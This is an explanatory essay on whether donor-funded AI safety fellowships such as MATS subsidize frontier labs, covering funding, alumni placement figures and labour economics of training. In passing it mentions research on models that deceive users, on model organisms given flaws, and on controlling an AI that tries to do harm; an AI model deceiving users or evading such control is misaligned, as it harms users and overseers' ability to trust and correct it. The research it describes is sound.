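# Philanthropically Trained AI Safety Researchers Who Join Frontier Labs

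## What are AI safety training programs, and who pays for them?

AI safety training programs are fellowships, courses and mentored research placements that prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Nonprofits run most of them, and philanthropic donors cover most of the cost. Participants usually attend for free and often receive a stipend. Funders call this capacity building, meaning spending that increases the number and skill of people working on a problem. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the number of people working full time on AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. Kairos and Constellation, two nonprofits that run such programs, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as research fellows in 2026.

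Some fellows go on to universities, charities or government institutes. Others join frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies could pay for the training themselves, which raises the question of whether donors are paying for it on their behalf.

Researchers who join frontier labs may do safety work or capabilities work. Safety work aims mainly to make AI systems less dangerous or to detect danger in them, such as by testing whether a model deceives its users. Capabilities work aims mainly to make the systems more powerful or more useful as products, such as by training a model to write better code. These definitions go by main aim because the same result can serve both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably improves safety and also makes the model easier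 to sell.

The rest depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the trainee, the lab or the field without the funded training. Suppose Anthropic would have hired a promising physicist anyway and spent three months teaching her to do alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. If a charity teaches her first, donors pay for training that the lab would otherwise have paid for, and the world gains no additional safety researcher. That is plainly a subsidy to industry. If she would otherwise have stayed in physics, donors have given the lab a researcher it would have lacked. That is also a subsidy, and probably a more valuable one, but a donor who wants more safety researchers inside labs may be quite happy with the result. So the fact that labs gain doesn't by itself show that donors wasted their money.

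### One applicant's path through MATS

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, is the largest AI safety research fellowship. It began in late 2021 with a pilot of about five people and now counts 631 alumni. Its summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki. In the autumn, MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three.

If the physicist, who is 27 like the median fellow, applies for the cohort that starts on January 19, 2027, she first completes a general application. It asks for her background, two written answers of a few hundred words and two referees, and includes a 20-minute reasoning test. If she picks the empirical track, one of seven, she then takes one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours for the coding. After that she applies to particular streams. A stream is a research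 agenda with one or more mentors, so choosing one is rather like choosing a PhD supervisor. Mentors read the applications, interview the people they like and often set their own work tests. Applicants and mentors then rank each other, and MATS uses the rankings to match them and makes offers in November.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said its latest round had accepted 4 or 5% of those who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who went on to apply to mentors. Kidd described selection as something like a service to the mentors. If a mentor would rather see how people handle a particular research problem than look at CVs and coding tests, MATS will find contractors to do the first round of marking. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has candidates spend ten hours on a small research project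 and present what they found.

Many of these mentors work at labs. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors from Anthropic formed a single stream with a shared application for that autumn. The mentors pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try a few out. From the second week, each fellow works on a project with the Anthropic researcher who pitched it as the main decision-maker. MATS tells applicants that people from this stream often end up at places like Anthropic, Redwood Research (a safety nonprofit) or OpenAI. In an older appeal to donors, MATS said one benefit to mentors is that scholars often make good research assistants and "future hires". An Anthropic researcher can therefore work with a possible colleague for months while donors pay the fellow's stipend.

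The stipend is $6,400 a month, and MATS also covers housing, meals, travel and a desk in Berkeley or London. Fellows on technical tracks can draw up to $16,000 a month for compute (rented processor time and paid model access), though they have to justify what they spend. MATS doesn't employ the fellows. The physicist works 40 hours a week on her project, including at least an hour with her mentor, and usually meets weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps when the project stalls. She hands in a research plan midway through and presents a poster at a symposium at the end.

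MATS offers an extension of 6 to 12 months, which starts about two weeks after the twelve-week main program ends and pays a stipend of $7,680 a month at current rates. MATS selects fellows for it based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their plan and poster, and about three quarters of fellows continue (MATS, 2026). The extension accounts for around 60% of the program's total researcher time.

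Research managers also give career advice and help with job applications during the program. By the time she applies, the physicist may have a paper with her name on it and a reference from a senior researcher, which Kidd thinks are what employers want. Hiring managers tell him that they have money and vacancies but can't find people who meet their bar. MATS advertises no condition on where she works next. It says that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, a category broad enough to include safety teams at labs.

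Kidd thinks that without programs like MATS, junior researchers would get grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor replied to their emails, while organizations went on struggling to grow. He also says that MATS tries to accelerate researchers more than to convert people to the cause, and that many of the applicants it turns away are already proficient. He is not a neutral source, but his claim is fairly modest. It suggests that a good share of fellows were heading for the field anyway and that MATS gets them there sooner and better trained. If so, the labs gain some mixture of training they didn't have to provide and people they would have found later or not at all, in proportions that are hard to know. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people working in it, and over 60% named a specific field-building project among the main influences on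 their career. That is decent evidence that programs like this matter to people, but the survey leaves out anyone who never entered the field, and those who named a project might have made the same choices without it.

### Other ways in

MATS comes fairly late in the pipeline, and Kidd advises applicants to try other programs as well. Many people start with an online course from BlueDot Impact, which has reached more than 7,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours. ARENA is a several-week bootcamp in London that teaches the machine learning engineering behind technical safety research. SPAR pairs students and professionals with a mentor for a part-time, remote project. Astra, a full-time fellowship at the Constellation research center in Berkeley, is the closest to MATS in form. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes fellows for a few months of policy research.

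Individual career grants pay one person to study or do research for a while outside a training program. These grants can be small, such as the $19,231 one recorded in *Adam Jermyn — Independent AI Alignment Research* by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some donors also pay for doctorates, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship.

### The donors

Coefficient Giving directs money that comes largely from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Only part of that paid for training researchers, since the team also funds career advice, student groups, conferences and shared offices.

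MATS depends heavily on this one source. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, of which about $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The 2024 list totals only $6.2 million, but it leaves out money that went to other charities on the program's behalf.

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 for the third MATS cohort and $1,240,840 for the fourth. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, it sent $732,631 through a charity called AI Safety Support. Another $2,641,368 went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*. The next two cohorts received $3,382,029 directly, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, and $2,381,609 through AI Safety Support, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS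 Program 6.0 + 7.0*. These grants, all listed on the funders' own pages, total about $11.9 million for five cohorts. The true total is higher because there were other grants for extensions and research expenses, but MATS still received far more in 2025 alone.

Other donors give much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $289,000 for MATS in 2025, about 1% of what MATS received that year. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also lists $756,000 for GovAI in the same round, but $696,000 of that was a matching pledge, which GovAI could claim only by raising money elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy also funds this kind of work, but the 2024 and 2025 lists show no gift to MATS under its name. It may have given through an intermediary, as several of the program's donors did.

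MATS lists no frontier lab among its cash donors for either year. Labs have given it credits for using their models, however. MATS estimates these were worth $35,000 from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 from Google in November 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in March 2026. The labs also supply mentors, whose time is expensive but isn't counted in the list of donations. A full account of who subsidizes whom would have to include the value of that time.

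### What one fellow costs

While raising money for the 2026 programs, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS was then offering a stipend of $15,000 and a compute budget of $12,000 for the summer. That leaves $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and any other overhead in the figure. This split is approximate, because Kidd says most fellows spend far less than their full compute budget.

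The $40,800 figure is probably less than donors now spend per fellow, because it is the marginal cost of adding one more person to a program that already has staff and offices. When MATS was smaller, it published both average and marginal costs. The average was about $35,000 per scholar before staff time, compared with $24,400 for one more scholar. Dividing the 2025 donations by the roughly 200 fellows a year that MATS then took gives about $104,000 each. This estimate is crude, since gifts in one year can pay for cohorts in the next, but it suggests that the average cost may be far above the marginal cost.

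The terms have also become more generous since Kidd gave his figure. For winter 2027, the stipend for the main program is $19,200, and the compute ceiling is $24,000 for non-technical fellows and $48,000 for technical ones, so the two together can exceed $40,800. Extensions add to the cost. In October 2024, a grant of $709,567 paid for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*, which is at least about $71,000 per person. At current rates, a fellow who does the main program and a six-month extension receives $65,280 in stipends, and one who does a twelve-month extension receives $111,360, not including compute or office space.

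## How many trainees end up at frontier labs, and in what jobs?

No training program has published a full count of its alumni at frontier labs. MATS has released the most data, and a rough guess from its partial figures is that 10 to 20% of its alumni work at a frontier lab, mostly on safety. Estimates of the share doing capabilities work range from about 1% to about 10%, probably in large part because people counted different groups and defined capabilities work differently.

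### What early alumni told MATS in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities.

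The 1.4% represents one person. MATS originally published 7%, or five people, and then removed four of them in a correction. Two had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, which put them outside the survey's scope. The other two first filled in the form in September 2024, too late for the data behind the published statistics.

Adding the two late respondents back gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS also gave this figure but called it misrepresentative, because several other alumni who replied in September or later were missing from the 74. The objection is fair, but ten more respondents, none of them in capabilities, would only lower the share to 3 out of 84, or 3.6%. Even if all of the four programs' alumni, about 157 people, had replied and only those three did capabilities work, the share would be 1.9%, still higher than the published number.

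But not all three were clearly doing capabilities work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model). Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was involved with startups meant to improve AI safety, at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First, so that person wasn't at a frontier lab and probably wasn't doing capabilities work by the definition used here. MATS therefore knew of two early alumni who did capabilities work at a lab, one of whom also did alignment.

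With numbers this small, one person more or less changes the result a lot. Even if the 72 respondents had been a random sample, one case among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7.5%. But they chose to reply, and about 85 others didn't. If one in ten of those 85 had been working on capabilities, the share for the whole group would have been about 6%. There is no direct evidence that they were, but someone who has moved to a product team may be less keen to fill in a form from a safety charity. Also, two of the three people who reported capabilities work replied late. Late respondents sometimes resemble people who never reply, so this is weak evidence that the survey missed others like them.

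The bigger problem is that the headline categories record the type of work but not the employer. A reader asked MATS whether "alignment/control" included safety jobs at labs, and what share of alumni worked at labs in any role. MATS answered that people on lab safety teams had generally chosen alignment and control, though some had ticked capabilities as well. One respondent, for example, was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Another was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Both jobs count as alignment, but only the Anthropic job is at a frontier lab, so the 49% could include few lab staff or many.

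The survey is also old, and many people answered it before they had settled into a career. Only 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round. Many were pursuing academic careers or considering government and policy work, and one had been applying for safety jobs for years without success. Labs have hired a lot of safety researchers since then. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold each year. The share of alumni at labs may well have risen, but we can't tell by how much from the 2024 results.

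### Looking people up

Christopher Clay avoided the problem of non-response by using public information to look up where 647 alumni of nine fellowships worked. Of these alumni, 218 came from MATS, 118 from GovAI and 84 from ERA, another research fellowship. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the 647, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety.

This figure leaves out safety teams, where most alumni at labs probably work, so it understates the share who work at labs. It can also include people in policy, security and operations, so it isn't quite the share in capabilities work. The 30 are best seen as a minimum for the number at labs in any job and a rough maximum for the number doing capabilities work there, assuming that people on safety teams do safety work.

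Job titles make even this division uncertain. The alumnus who was joining Hubinger's team had the title "Member of Technical Staff". If a public profile gives only that title and the company's name, a reader can't tell whether the person studies deceptive models or trains the next product. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, used personal judgment rather than a formal definition to decide who worked in AI safety, and described the results as directional. A forum user asked for a breakdown by lab and role, and Clay offered to look at the question again.

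The mix of programs also lowers the percentage. Several of the nine train policy researchers, and one, Tarbell, trains journalists, and few of these people would ever be candidates for a job training models. If all 30 had come through MATS, they would make up 14% of its 218 profiles. Other fellowships must have sent a few people to labs as well, so the true figure for MATS is probably between 4.5% and 14%. The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship at the time and would hardly have moved on to a job yet.

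Adding up each program's own alumni count would count many people more than once. Clay found that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 11% did another fellowship afterwards, with rates of 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, so a low share at labs soon after a program may just mean that some trainees have not joined one yet.

BlueDot Impact studied an earlier stage of the pipeline by looking up the 342 people accepted onto its 2022 alignment course and surveying them in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of them, or 36%, were working more or less full time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. This percentage is based on everyone BlueDot accepted, which is a better denominator than only those who answered a survey. But BlueDot's total, like the MATS survey's, combines safety staff at labs with everyone else in the field.

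### The claim that 80% work in AI safety

MATS's later figures are larger but don't separate frontier labs from other employers. In autumn 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". Of the employers named, the first three are frontier labs, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and the rest are outside research organizations.

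MATS later gave the 80% figure both with and without the limit to people who graduated before 2025. In one notice for its summer 2026 program, MATS said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in the field, without the limit, and gave a total of 446 fellows. In another notice for the same round, it kept the limit. Kidd applied the 80% to all 446 fellows in his interview, which would make 357 people. But that total appears to include the 98 fellows from summer 2025. Without them there are at most 348 alumni, and 80% of those is 278.

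The definition of working in the field also shifts. Kidd said in the interview that 80% had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. Donors are still paying for those researchers' work, whereas labs pay their own staff. MATS's current figure is 75%. The drop might mean that more people are leaving the field, or only that the count now includes those who finished in 2025, some of whom may not have found jobs yet.

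Kidd came closer to separating the labs in comments under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He estimated that 22% of all alumni did AI safety work at for-profit companies and that about 2% did capabilities work at frontier labs. Very few worked at OpenAI in any role. The 22% corrected an earlier figure of 27% "at frontier labs", which was a share of only the alumni working in AI safety and included those at any for-profit company.

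That correction matters because many for-profit companies in this field are startups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire. Around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organization. If half of them founded for-profit companies, they would account for 5 of the 22 percentage points, before counting anyone they hired. Subtracting the people at startups and adding those who do other work at labs gives roughly the 10 to 20% suggested above, though a proper count from MATS could easily prove this estimate wrong.

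One table, in an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, has a column headed "frontier lab", but the column is not a reliable measure of the share of alumni at labs. The analysis doesn't define the term, and the cohorts in the table have between 4 and 20 people each. Respondents opted in and, according to the analysis, lean heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. In every cohort, the percentages for "AI safety org" and "frontier lab" add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap or "frontier lab" must mean something broader than its name.

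According to MATS, mentors in the winter 2023–24 program judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. Ryan Kidd wrote in his forum comments, collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, that 87% of alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety institute and that several worked at the UK's. The two groups probably overlap a lot, and most of these people can take only one job at a time.

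### Eight safety jobs for each capabilities job

In 2026 Kidd wrote that, in MATS's long-run career data, alumni in safety roles outnumbered those in capabilities roles 8 to 1. If 75 to 80% of alumni work in safety, then 9 or 10% work in capabilities, which is much higher than his earlier figure of 2%.

The earlier estimates imply very different ratios. In Kidd's 2025 figures, 80% work in safety and 2% do capabilities work at frontier labs, a ratio of 40:1. The 2024 survey gives about 56:1 if independent researchers count as safety workers and 35:1 if they don't.

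Kidd hasn't explained the gap between 2% and 8:1. The ratio may include capabilities jobs outside frontier labs, such as those at smaller AI companies. MATS may also have started to classify ambiguous jobs more strictly, or to count every role a person has held, so that someone who moved from a safety team to a product team appears on both sides of the ratio. More alumni may also have gone into capabilities work, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a fivefold rise in about a year. A broader definition of capabilities work probably accounts for much of it.

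The 8:1 ratio still deserves more weight than the 1.4% from 2024. It is newer, it draws on career records over time, and the person who reported it had an interest in a more flattering number. But it is reported in a single sentence, without a table or definitions. It doesn't separate frontier labs from other employers, and it leaves out alumni who do neither kind of work. Whether 8:1 is a good result also depends on how much damage one extra capabilities researcher does.

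### The missing count

Nobody has published the share of a program's alumni who work at each frontier lab, split between safety teams and other teams. MATS is in the best position to do so. In reply to a reader's question about the 2024 survey, MATS said it was researching where each alumnus worked and would share the results separately. A useful breakdown would include the number of alumni MATS couldn't trace and a separate category for those with unclear job titles.

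A count of trainees at frontier labs would also have to include how long ago they finished training. MATS followed up the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension about five months after the extension ended. That is long enough to see who has found work, but someone who spends two years at a nonprofit and then moves to Anthropic would be counted as a nonprofit employee. A donor who wants to know how much training ends up benefiting labs would need another follow-up of the same cohort after three or four years.

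Even a complete count would not show what trainees would have done without the programs. BlueDot is one of the few programs that have tried to estimate this. Of the 105 people from its 2022 course who had newly entered the field, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. So the course mostly helped people who already wanted to work in AI safety, much as Kidd says of MATS.

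Training can also lead people into capabilities work instead of safety. One commenter under Kidd's essay had helped MIRI with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect they remembered having was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but had decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. This is only one case, and the commenter thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. But in a count of alumni at labs, that participant would look the same as someone who had been heading for OpenAI all along.

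MATS could better estimate its effect on who joins frontier labs by tracking the people it nearly accepted. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and some of those whom mentors ranked too low for an offer went on a waiting list, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS data. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer should be fairly similar. If MATS checked in a few years and found equal numbers from both groups at Anthropic, that would suggest the fellowship had done little to change who works there, though it might still have made its fellows better researchers.

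## Who gains when a donor pays for the training?

Even if MATS published a full count of its alumni and it showed 15% working at frontier labs, donors wouldn't know how much the labs had gained. Suppose a fellowship makes the physicist worth an extra $100,000 a year to Anthropic. She gets the benefit if Anthropic has to pay her that much more to hire her, and Anthropic gets it if her pay stays the same. Economists have a fairly well-developed theory of this split because they have long wondered why any firm trains workers who are free to leave.

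### Why the worker might get everything

The older view was that firms would train too few people because rivals could hire the trainees away. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) traces this view to Arthur Pigou in 1912. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, thought it was mostly mistaken. He distinguished general skills, which raise workers' output at many employers, from firm-specific skills, which raise it only at their current one.

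Suppose the physicist can produce work worth $300,000 a year at any lab, and many labs compete for her. None can hire her for less than $300,000, because another lab would offer slightly more and still profit. She then learns to run interpretability experiments, which raises her output to $400,000 at every lab. Competition then raises her pay to $400,000. Her employer makes no profit on her before or after the training, so it has no reason to pay for it.

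The training can still happen, because the researcher gains from it and can pay for it by accepting a low wage while she learns. Her pay during training is W = MP − C, where MP is what she could have produced in that time and C is the full cost of the training, including the work she doesn't do. At $300,000 a year, she could have produced $75,000 of work in three months, so if the training costs $40,000, a competitive firm pays her $35,000. She earns the $40,000 back within five months of finishing. Becker replied to Pigou that nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it, so a rival that hires her away has to pay her the full price for it.

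One of Becker's examples resembles a charity that pays for training. The US military taught people to fly, bore much of the cost, and then paid trained pilots less than the airlines did. It found recruits easily but lost many of them afterwards. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots at the time had received much of their training in the armed forces. If the airlines had to pay each pilot what he was worth, taxpayers were mostly subsidizing the pilots rather than the airlines.

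By the same reasoning, a donor-funded fellowship is a gift to the fellow. If the physicist would have paid the $40,000 herself, the donor has helped somebody who was about to earn a lot more anyway. If she had no savings and no bank would lend against her future skills, the donor has made worthwhile training possible, though a loan might have too.

Firm-specific skills at a lab might include knowing the internal tools and who understands which part of the code. Other labs won't pay for this knowledge, so it doesn't improve her outside offers, and her employer can keep some of the return. But if the employer paid for all the training and kept all the return, it would lose its investment whenever somebody quit, while a worker who did the same would lose hers if the firm fired her. Becker therefore expected them to share both the cost and the return, with W = MP − (1 − *a*)C, where *a* is the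 fraction of the return that goes to the firm and also the fraction of the cost it bears. For purely general skills, *a* is zero.

Fellows learn mostly general skills, even in the fellowship that Anthropic runs itself, where they work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. Anthropic pays these fellows $3,850 a week, although Becker's theory predicts that they would bear the cost of general training themselves.

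### How an employer keeps part of the return

Many other firms pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of German apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and end in an outside exam. In 1991 an apprentice cost the employer about 30,000 marks a year and produced work worth about 12,000. Even under assumptions chosen to keep the cost estimate low, firms with 500 or more employees lost about 7,500 marks per apprentice. American temp agencies taught office skills to anyone who wanted to learn, without obliging them to stay.

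To explain this, let *f*(*t*) be the yearly output of a worker with an amount *t* of training, and *w*(*t*) her yearly pay. The firm's profit on her is *f*(*t*) − *w*(*t*). It isn't enough for this to be positive. If a lab makes $50,000 on every researcher, trained or not, it gains nothing from training one. The lab gains only when

*f*′(*t*) > *w*′(*t*),

meaning that a bit more training raises her output by more than it raises her pay. Economists call this wage compression. A firm that bears the whole cost, *c*(*t*), will keep training her until *c*′(*t*) = *f*′(*t*) − *w*′(*t*), where the next bit of training costs as much as it adds to profit. In Becker's competitive market the right-hand side is always zero.

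*Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* argues that wage compression makes firms more willing to pay for general training but isn't required. Whether it is required matters less when a donor has already paid. Leaving aside any effect on how long a researcher stays, the lab's yearly gain from her training is the rise in her output minus the rise in her pay.

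The most common reason for compression is that changing jobs takes time. The physicist would need months to find another lab, and the lab would need months to replace her. Both would lose if she left, so they bargain over her pay. If bargaining gives her 60% of what she produces, she gets 60% of any increase in her output and the lab gets 40%.

Private information about ability can have the same effect. Acemoglu (2024) sets out a simple model of this in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9*. As an illustration, a lab hires 100 people, and only the lab learns that 80 are able and 20 are not. It lets the 20 go. Another 20, all able, leave because they don't like the place. Rivals see 40 people looking for work, can't tell them apart, and offer each of them the average of what the group would produce. If training adds $100,000 to the output of each able person and nothing to that of the others,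 it raises rivals' offers by only $50,000. The lab therefore has to raise pay by only $50,000 to keep its 60 able researchers, and it keeps the other $50,000 of each one's added output.

The lab gains extra from the training only if it raises abler people's output by more than other people's. If it added $100,000 to everyone's output, rivals would offer $100,000 more in pay and the lab would keep nothing extra. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but I would be surprised if research training helped everyone equally.

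There is some evidence that firms hold down the pay of workers they have trained when outsiders can't judge those workers' ability. German apprentices who left their firm for military service had a reason for leaving that every employer could see. According to Acemoglu, they were on average less able than the apprentices who stayed, yet they earned more.

The third source of compression is employer power. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher who insists on working with those models has few possible employers. Becker noted that a firm with hardly any competition for its workers can treat nearly all their skills as specific to it. General and specific skills can also reinforce each other. Knowing how to design an experiment is worth more when a researcher also knows the lab's code, and she would lose that combination if she moved to another lab. *The Theory of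 Human Capital Revisited* (2002) finds that being able to give specific training leads an employer to invest in general training too.

We don't know how compressed researchers' wages are. In two sets of American survey data that Acemoglu and Pischke discuss, the productivity growth associated with training was ten times the wage growth. But the employers rated productivity subjectively, and most of them were very different from Anthropic.

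### Hiring people whom someone else trained

When wages are compressed, Pigou's worry applies again, in a narrower form. Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, calls skills "transferable" when several employers can use them but wages don't reflect their full value. A firm that teaches such skills keeps part of the return if the worker stays, but if she leaves, her next employer gets part of it without having paid for the training. The first firm doesn't count the next employer's gain when deciding how many people to train, so it trains too few.

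*A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition* (Stevens, 1994) found that this problem is worst at intermediate levels of competition. An employer with no rivals has nobody to lose its trainees to. If there are hundreds of equally good rivals, the worker captures the whole return on the training, leaving nothing for the next employer. Frontier AI seems to fall in between, with a handful of labs that compete imperfectly.

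A charity is an even more extreme case than an ordinary firm, which keeps some of its trainees and recovers part of its spending through them. MATS doesn't employ its fellows, so any return that goes to employers goes to other organizations. Stevens also assumes that trainees know about jobs at the firm that trained them but have to search for others, which gives that firm an advantage in hiring them. Anthropic has much the same advantage with fellows in its MATS stream, except that donors pay their stipends.

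The shortage that hiring managers describe to Kidd is also consistent with this account. In a competitive market, a lab that wanted more researchers would raise its offer until it got them or until they were no longer worth the salary. If a lab would hire more researchers at the current salary, each is presumably worth more to it than that salary. Stevens reports that Acemoglu interpreted skill shortages in much the same way. The managers' accounts are weak evidence about AI labs, though, because managers in any industry will say that good people are hard to find.

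Moen and Rosén (2004), in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, do not accept that these frictions justify a subsidy. They show that search costs needn't distort training if firms and workers can coordinate, for example through long-term contracts. Without such coordination, they find too little investment in general training, but subsidies still make things worse in their model. Like Stevens, they judge the result by the welfare of firms and workers. A donor to AI safety is mostly trying to help other people, and so could reasonably pay for training in a market that Moen and Rosén would not subsidize.

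### The physicist's extra $100,000

Suppose, for illustration, that the physicist finishes MATS and works at Anthropic for three years, and that the training raises the value of her output by $100,000 a year. If her pay rises by $100,000, Anthropic keeps none of the gain. If it rises by $60,000, Anthropic keeps $40,000 a year, or $120,000 over the three years.

If Anthropic would otherwise have trained her itself, the donors have also saved it that cost, which can be roughly estimated from its own fellowship. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the stipend comes to a little over $65,000 for the four months. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page gives a compute budget of about $15,000 a month, which adds $60,000. The total is about $125,000, not counting benefits, desks and the mentors' time.

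However, adding this $125,000 to the $120,000 would be wrong. If Anthropic would have trained her anyway, the donors changed only who paid for the training, and Anthropic would have had the same researcher and the same $40,000 a year without them.

| What Anthropic would have done without the donors | Yearly rise in her pay from training | Anthropic's gain over three years | Her gain over three years |
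|---|---|---|---|
| Hired her untrained | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Hired her untrained | $60,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Trained her itself for $125,000 | $60,000 | $125,000 | Little or nothing |

The table leaves out the case in which she would have stayed in physics. In that case, Anthropic gains the value of her work minus her pay, less what it would have gained by hiring someone else. That could be much more than $120,000 if the job would otherwise have stayed empty, or close to nothing if the next candidate was about as good.

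The third row also depends on Anthropic having a reason to pay for the training. If her pay rises by the full $100,000, the lab recovers none of what it spent on training her. Even if the lab keeps $40,000 a year, it needs just over three years to recover $125,000. A profit-seeking lab that pays on these terms must expect people to stay longer, expect to keep more than 40% of the gain itself, or value the research people do while they learn.

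Competition for new hires could shrink the lab's gain further. In Acemoglu's model, firms expect to profit from workers later, so they compete for them by raising starting pay until that profit is gone. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want the physicist, each can anticipate the $120,000 and offer her some of it as a signing bonus. If only Anthropic makes an offer, it can keep the full amount. Donors might therefore learn more about the labs' share from the number of offers a fellow has when she finishes than from her salary. MATS could ask fellows for this number.

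Most fellows don't go to labs. If 15 in every 100 do, in line with the rough range for MATS, and the lab makes $120,000 on each, labs gain $18,000 per fellow trained. That is a good deal less than donors spend. It is less than half of Kidd's marginal cost of $40,800, and about a sixth of the $104,000 that comes from dividing donations by fellows.

To replace the invented 60:40 split with a real estimate, someone would have to compare the output and pay of similar hires with and without a fellowship. Labs have performance ratings and salary data, but ratings don't measure the dollar value of someone's work, and labs may not want to share either. Data on pay after a job change is easier to get. Acemoglu and Pischke cite a study in which off-site vocational courses raised wages much less with the current employer than with later ones, which suggests that the current employer was keeping part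 of the return. MATS could ask alumni what they earned at their first lab and at their next employer. The most informative answers would come from people who left for a reason unrelated to their work, such as a partner's move, because they resemble the German conscripts. If their pay jumps, the first lab was probably paying them less than their work was worth.

### Cheaper researchers for everyone

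Becker's result that the employer gains nothing assumes a fixed market wage for the skill. A large enough training program can lower that wage, and employers then pay less for all staff with similar skills, including those who were never fellows. Airlines may well have benefited from military training in this way, even if they paid every pilot the market wage.

Suppose employers have 1,000 safety researchers on $400,000 a year, which is within the annualized range that Anthropic offers the senior outsiders on its residency. If donors add ten more, and this 1% increase in supply lowers pay by 0.2%, each of the original 1,000 costs $800 less a year. Employers then save $800,000 a year, or $80,000 for each researcher added. Whatever the size of the workforce, the annual saving for each person added is the salary times ε, where ε is the percentage fall in pay when supply grows by 1%.

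That saving is twice the $40,000 margin in the earlier example, but I made up the 0.2. If it were 0.02, the saving would be $8,000. The saving comes out of the pay of researchers already in the field, and it goes to nonprofits and universities as well as labs. It exists only if the new people would not otherwise have competed for these jobs. Some alumni also found organizations and hire researchers, which pushes pay back up.

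Measuring this would require several years of data on pay offers for safety roles, pay for other machine learning roles at the same labs, and the number of people leaving training programs each year. Demand has also been growing, so even if pay rises while MATS expands, it might have risen faster without MATS. MATS's move to three cohorts a year provides a change in supply to study, but MATS may have expanded partly because employers wanted more people. A sudden change in Coefficient Giving's budget for reasons unrelated to the job market would be a better test.

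### Would the labs have paid for it themselves?

At least one lab clearly pays for some general training. Besides its fellowship, Anthropic has a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. It lasts up to six months, requires no background in machine learning, and pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata. Anthropic wants residents to be able to continue in AI research afterwards, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". A full six-month residency costs Anthropic $175,000 to $250,000 in pay alone, and the resident could then join a competitor.

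The $125,000 bought research as well as training, since over 80% of the fellows in Anthropic's previous cohorts produced papers. Work can account for an even larger share of the money. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* notice offers philosophers, economists and lawyers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, and their tasks include building tests and training environments for Claude. Training could therefore account for well under the full cost of a fellowship.

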